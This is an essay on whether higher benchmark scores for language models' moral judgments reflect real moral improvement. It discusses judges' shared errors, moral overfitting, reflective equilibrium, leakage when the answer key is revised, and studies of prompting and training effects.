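A higher score would show that the model agrees with more of the judgments that suitable people would give on new cases. Whether that counts as moral improvement depends on whether those judgments are right. Reusable holdouts, restricted feedback and fresh cases reduce the error from reusing one limited sample. They don't correct mistakes the judges share, because the same kind of people will make the same mistakes on fresh cases.

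### Mistakes that a fresh sample repeats

Suppose 10% of the judgments in the target population are mistaken, and the mistakes follow a pattern, perhaps because people are too tolerant of cruelty to farm animals. Two models give the right verdict on 95% of the cases that people judge correctly. Where people are mistaken, one model repeats the mistake 95% of the time and the other repeats it 5% of the time.

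| Model | Agreement with people's judgments | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the common mistakes | 95% | 86% |
| Corrects them | 86% | 95% |

The selection loop would keep the worse model. A sealed set of a million cases would favour it too, with greater statistical confidence.

Random mistakes, such as verdicts from judges who misread a case, do much less harm. No model can learn to predict them, so they narrow the gap between two models' scores but leave the better model ahead. Errors in GETA's classifier can also narrow this gap.

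Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) illustrate this point with arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would also predict their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. In arithmetic, though, anyone can check the answer without relying on people's answers.

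### Moral theories that fit too well

Audrey Powers raises a related worry about philosophers' own theories in *Moral Overfitting* (2025), which describes much of ethics as model-building. A moral model takes the plain facts of a case and predicts whether an act is right or wrong. The data are cases paired with intuitive verdicts, such as the verdict "wrong" for a doctor killing a healthy patient to provide organs for five others. When a theory gives an unwelcome verdict, philosophers usually add a condition to it or replace it. Powers argues that too many such repairs can produce a theory that fits the known cases but predicts new ones badly, and that ethicists have no accepted practice for preventing this.

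Powers's historical example is Kant's view of marriage. Kant held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that makes no distinction between men and women. He also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers treats this second belief as an extra parameter, which makes the principle fit the common view among people around Kant that unequal marriage was acceptable. She doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. The enlarged theory also predicts that inequality in income and public life is acceptable.

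A statistician might not call this overfitting. If Kant had withheld half of his neighbours' verdicts and tested both versions of the theory on them, the version that treats the husband as superior would presumably have scored higher, despite being mistaken, because the same neighbours also accepted women's exclusion from public life. The extra parameter captured a real regularity in verdicts that were wrong. Powers grants that overfitting was not the theory's only problem.

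Her trolley examples are closer to the statistical problem. A simple rule about harming one person to save many generates both the switch case and the footbridge case. The philosopher Frances Kamm has added many more cases. In her Tractor Case, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the trolley still hits a person, but it stops the tractor by pressing a switch. The index of Kamm's 2022 book lists 25 cases under the trolley problem. A theory with a separate clause for each case would fit all 25 but might not help with a new one. Powers suggests that ethicists should revise their theories mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of moral evaluation, which might mean leaving the Tractor Cases unexplained.

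Scientists often guard against overfitting by withholding some of their data, but Powers doubts that this suits ethics. She asks how ethicists would choose which data to withhold, and whether they have enough good data to spare. She also points out that a clear sky shows that a forecast of clouds was wrong, but no similar observation can show whether the bystander should have turned the trolley.

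A developer is better placed than a philosopher to choose the withheld cases and to collect enough of them. The developer can choose them at random, as long as related cases, such as the two Tractor Cases, stay together. Collecting enough is largely a matter of money, and a developer can pay for another thousand cases. A philosopher may have a few dozen famous cases and be reluctant to ignore any of them.

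Testing a theory on unseen verdicts also exposes ad hoc repairs, even if nobody knows the moral facts. Suppose a theory matches the verdicts in 15 of 25 published trolley cases, and adding ten special clauses makes it match all 25. If both versions then match about 120 of 200 newly written cases, the clauses only reproduce the published verdicts. The test only requires that whoever wrote the clauses had not seen the new verdicts.

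This is a good reply to the worry about ad hoc clauses, but buying more data doesn't show whether the data are good. Another thousand verdicts from Kant's neighbours would only have made the husband's superiority seem better supported. Powers's preference for clean cases also has a drawback. A set of clean cases would probably give a more dependable score, but it would cover a narrower range of cases than people bring to a chatbot.

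### Judgments that are meant to change

Reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls introduced, lets people revise mistaken judgments. In the wide version that Brophy recommends for aligning language models, a person tries to bring considered judgments, moral principles and background theories into agreement, and may revise any of them. For example, someone who learns from psychology that people's answers depend on how a question is worded may drop a judgment that once seemed certain. A person who believes the majority should always decide may give up that principle because it conflicts with the judgment that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience.

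When a model disagrees with a held-out judgment, only the model can be changed. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) lists four things people can do when a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case. They can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. A developer who selects models by their score on a fixed set of judgments has a reason only to change the principle, because a model loses a point if it follows a sound principle and the held-out judgment is mistaken.

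Critics of reflective equilibrium, including the philosophers R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, objected that it may just systematise the prejudices people start with. As Brophy recounts, its defenders reply that background theories with independent support can overturn even strong intuitions. Nobody can defend a fixed test set this way, because new evidence doesn't change its verdicts. Even if psychologists showed that 50 of them came from misleading wording, the model would still need to match those 50 to get full marks.

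If the judgments are allowed to change, careful people may change them differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a computer simulation in which each agent adjusts a rule and its verdicts on cases until the two agree. Every agent reaches an equilibrium, but a community of agents rarely converges on a small number of equilibria. Shared intuitions, the same starting rules and similar ways of handling conflicts all reduce the divergence, but they don't always eliminate it. One agent may ignore an intuition that leads another to change its rule, and the two may then treat later cases differently.

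The simulated agents never discuss their conclusions, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that such interaction probably helps real communities agree. Without discussion, two panels that separately revised the same 1,000 verdicts could produce different answer keys, each supported by good reasons. The same model might score 86% on one and 81% on the other.

### Correcting the answer key

A developer can still correct mistaken verdicts, but has to be careful about which ones to review. Reviewing the cases where the best model disagrees with the set can find mistakes, since a strong model will sometimes be right, but it also opens a new route for leakage, in which the judgments move towards the model.

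Suppose a model matches all 800 clear verdicts and 100 of the 200 contested ones in the earlier set of 1,000 cases, scoring 90%. New judges then review only the 100 cases it missed. Because people are evenly split on these cases, the judges reverse about 50 of the verdicts, and each reversal turns a miss into a match. The score rises to about 95%, although the model hasn't changed and would still agree with 90% of fresh judgments. By comparison, picking the best of 100 independent revisions inflated the score on this set by only 1.8 points.

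The review also distorts comparisons. An equally good rival model whose answers on the contested cases are unrelated to the favoured model's would still score about 90%, so the favoured model would appear five points better.

If the judges had reviewed all 200 contested cases, about 50 matches would have become misses and the score would have stayed the same. Reviewing a sample of the matches takes less work and can reveal the bias. Suppose the judges review the 100 misses mixed with 100 of the 900 matches, chosen at random, without knowing which are which. They reverse about 50 of the misses and five or six of the matches. At that rate, they would reverse about 50 of all 900 matches, which cancels the gain. The estimate from this small sample is uncertain by about two points, but that is precise enough to detect a false gain of five.

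The developer can prevent most of this with a revision procedure written before any model is scored:

- A rule that ignores the models' answers determines which cases to review. It might select every case on which the original judges were split, or every case that a disputed principle covers.
- The judges see neither the models' answers nor their arguments.
- For each change, the judges record the old verdict, the new one and their reason.
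- The developer rescores every model on both versions of the set, including models rejected earlier.

Principles can also leak information. If the developer notices that the favoured model is lenient about white lies and then proposes a principle that permits them, the reviewers may correct dozens of verdicts in the model's favour without seeing its answers. Whoever proposes the principles should therefore know as little about the models' answers as the judges do.

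### Gains that last but are not moral progress

Some changes raise the score on every fresh set without improving the model's moral judgment. Suppose a model answers "it depends" on 5% of yes-or-no cases, and the scoring program marks each one wrong. The developer then tells the model always to choose yes or no. Even if the model guesses on those cases, it will get about half of them right, which raises its score by about 2.5 points on the old set and on any new one.

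Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, found much larger effects from instructions. They gave twelve language models arguments taken from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories. In some questions the model saw the premises and had to supply the conclusion, and in others it saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. The score combined precision p, the share of the model's claims that were correct, with recall r, the share of the correct claims that the model found:

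F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

A model that lists four possible conclusions, only one of them correct, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. It scores 0.4, even though it found the right answer.

The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues also tried different instructions on five models. Telling the models how many premises to list raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.49 to 0.67. Asking for a single conclusion raised GPT-5.1 to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.20. Removing the source text barely lowered scores and often raised them, probably because the models already knew these well-known arguments.

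All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited each one best, but the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the results, which inflates the scores. When every model got the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Format therefore explains much of why the scores were low, but not all of the differences between models. The results are preliminary, since a single model generated all the reference arguments and the automated grader agreed only moderately with a human. Still, a developer who found better instructions would probably see the gain again on fresh arguments, and could easily mistake it for better moral reasoning.

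Training can also produce lasting gains of the wrong kind. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that, in each dilemma as formally stated, no action could satisfy both duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the viewpoint of an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared its answers in pairs, and the training rewarded those it judged better argued.

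The model was a fairly good judge of arguments before training. In a separate check on pairs of arguments that people had rated, it chose the higher-rated one 78.5% of the time, counting only pairs where it made the same choice whichever argument came first. After training, the researchers tested its moral judgment on ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, and 709 fables.

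| Held-out measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, and these gains carried over to material outside its training. A fresh test of consistency would have confirmed them. But the model still sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before, accepted users' assumptions more often, and did slightly worse on the fables. Its answers also contained more words such as "must" and "should", which the reward favoured more than any other language feature the researchers measured.

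Two variant training runs gave the same mixed result. Even without training, four worked examples in the prompt cut verdict changes to 2.1%, but acceptance of users' framing rose to 29.0%. The researchers trained only one size of model, once per setup, and picking the moral of a fable may test reading as much as moral judgment, so I would not conclude much from the three-point drop on fables. The steadier verdicts and unchanged siding with the narrator are together more informative, because neither measure relies on another model to grade the answers.

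### Is matching verdicts the right test?

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers rely too much on verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one evaluated verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with some reference standard. Only ten considered whether verdicts were reasonable, regardless of whether they matched a particular answer. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complicated moral problems, so researchers can't expect to have a true answer for the model to match except in extreme cases.

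Adding up the judges' verdicts may not help. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that majority judgments can be inconsistent even when each judge is consistent. For example, suppose three judges agree that breaking a certain promise is wrong if and only if the promise was freely given and breaking it would cause harm.

| | Freely given? | Harmful to break? | Wrong to break? |
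|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a test set includes all three majority answers, any model that applies the agreed rule consistently must miss at least one of them.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold models to the standards people in a diverse society use with one another. A model should give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. The reasons it gives should also be the ones that led to its verdicts, but none of the surveyed papers checked this.

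They also object that nearly all the papers used short scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts, whereas an adviser in real life has to notice them among other details. Kilov and colleagues, who include all three of the survey's authors, tested how much this matters. Six language models and a group of people without philosophical training explained which features of a case mattered morally, how important each was and why. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

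On twelve published cases, no model did worse than the untrained group on any measure, and most did better on some. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these new cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than the untrained group at identifying the morally relevant features. The researchers estimate that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones.

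The reversal is modest, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Training data may have included the published cases, so some of the drop could come from the new cases being unfamiliar rather than from the difficulty of finding the relevant facts. The human answers were also the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the untrained group on the new cases, which makes me wonder how well the assessors could recognise good moral reasoning. But the concern about packaged cases doesn't depend on these results alone. If a developer's old and new test sets both consist of packaged cases, a model could score higher on every new set without doing better when people use it.

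The critique is convincing about contested cases with a single recorded answer, but less convincing as a way to prevent overfitting through repeated selection. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are unreasonable and which reasons are adequate, and a developer who repeatedly selects models on those decisions can overfit to them too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also improved consistency, one of the proposed requirements, without improving moral judgment. Accepting a range of verdicts does remove one source of false gains, since a model can't score higher by luck on a case where either answer counts as reasonable.

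### What the score estimates

The meaning of a score also depends on what makes a moral judgment true, if anything does. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, agreement with human judgments is indirect evidence that a model is right. Suppose a share w of the judgments is mistaken, and a model agrees with a share s of them. On yes-or-no cases, the model is right on between s − w and s + w of the cases. A rise in agreement therefore guarantees moral improvement only if it is larger than 2w. That means a gain of more than 20 percentage points if 10% of the judgments are mistaken, or more than two if 1% are.

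Smaller gains can still be good evidence if the revision mainly changed answers on cases that people tend to judge well. A developer might reasonably trust a gain on cases of gratuitous cruelty more than one on cases where the judges benefit from the practice they are judging. But nobody can measure w directly. Powers assumes realism for simplicity, but leaves open whether and how we could check a model's predictions against the moral facts.

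On one anti-realist view, there are no independent moral facts, and moral truth is whatever a community judges. The community's settled judgments then can't be mistaken by its own standard, and a model that agrees with them is morally accurate. The developer would still have to choose a community. A model that perfectly matched the verdicts of Kant's neighbours, including those on marriage, would be badly wrong by our standard even though it was morally perfect by theirs.

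Other anti-realists are constructivists, who hold that moral truth depends on what people would accept after suitable reflection. Present judgments can be mistaken, because further reflection might overturn them. The score measures agreement with present judgments, so a model that gave the answers people would accept after reflection would lose points wherever the two differ. On this view, a documented procedure for revising the judgments is part of working out the right answers, as well as a way to repair the test.

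An error theorist, who thinks all claims about right and wrong are false, would not call a higher score moral improvement. They could still use the score to predict how often people would agree with the model, which may be useful to a company that wants its users to trust its product.
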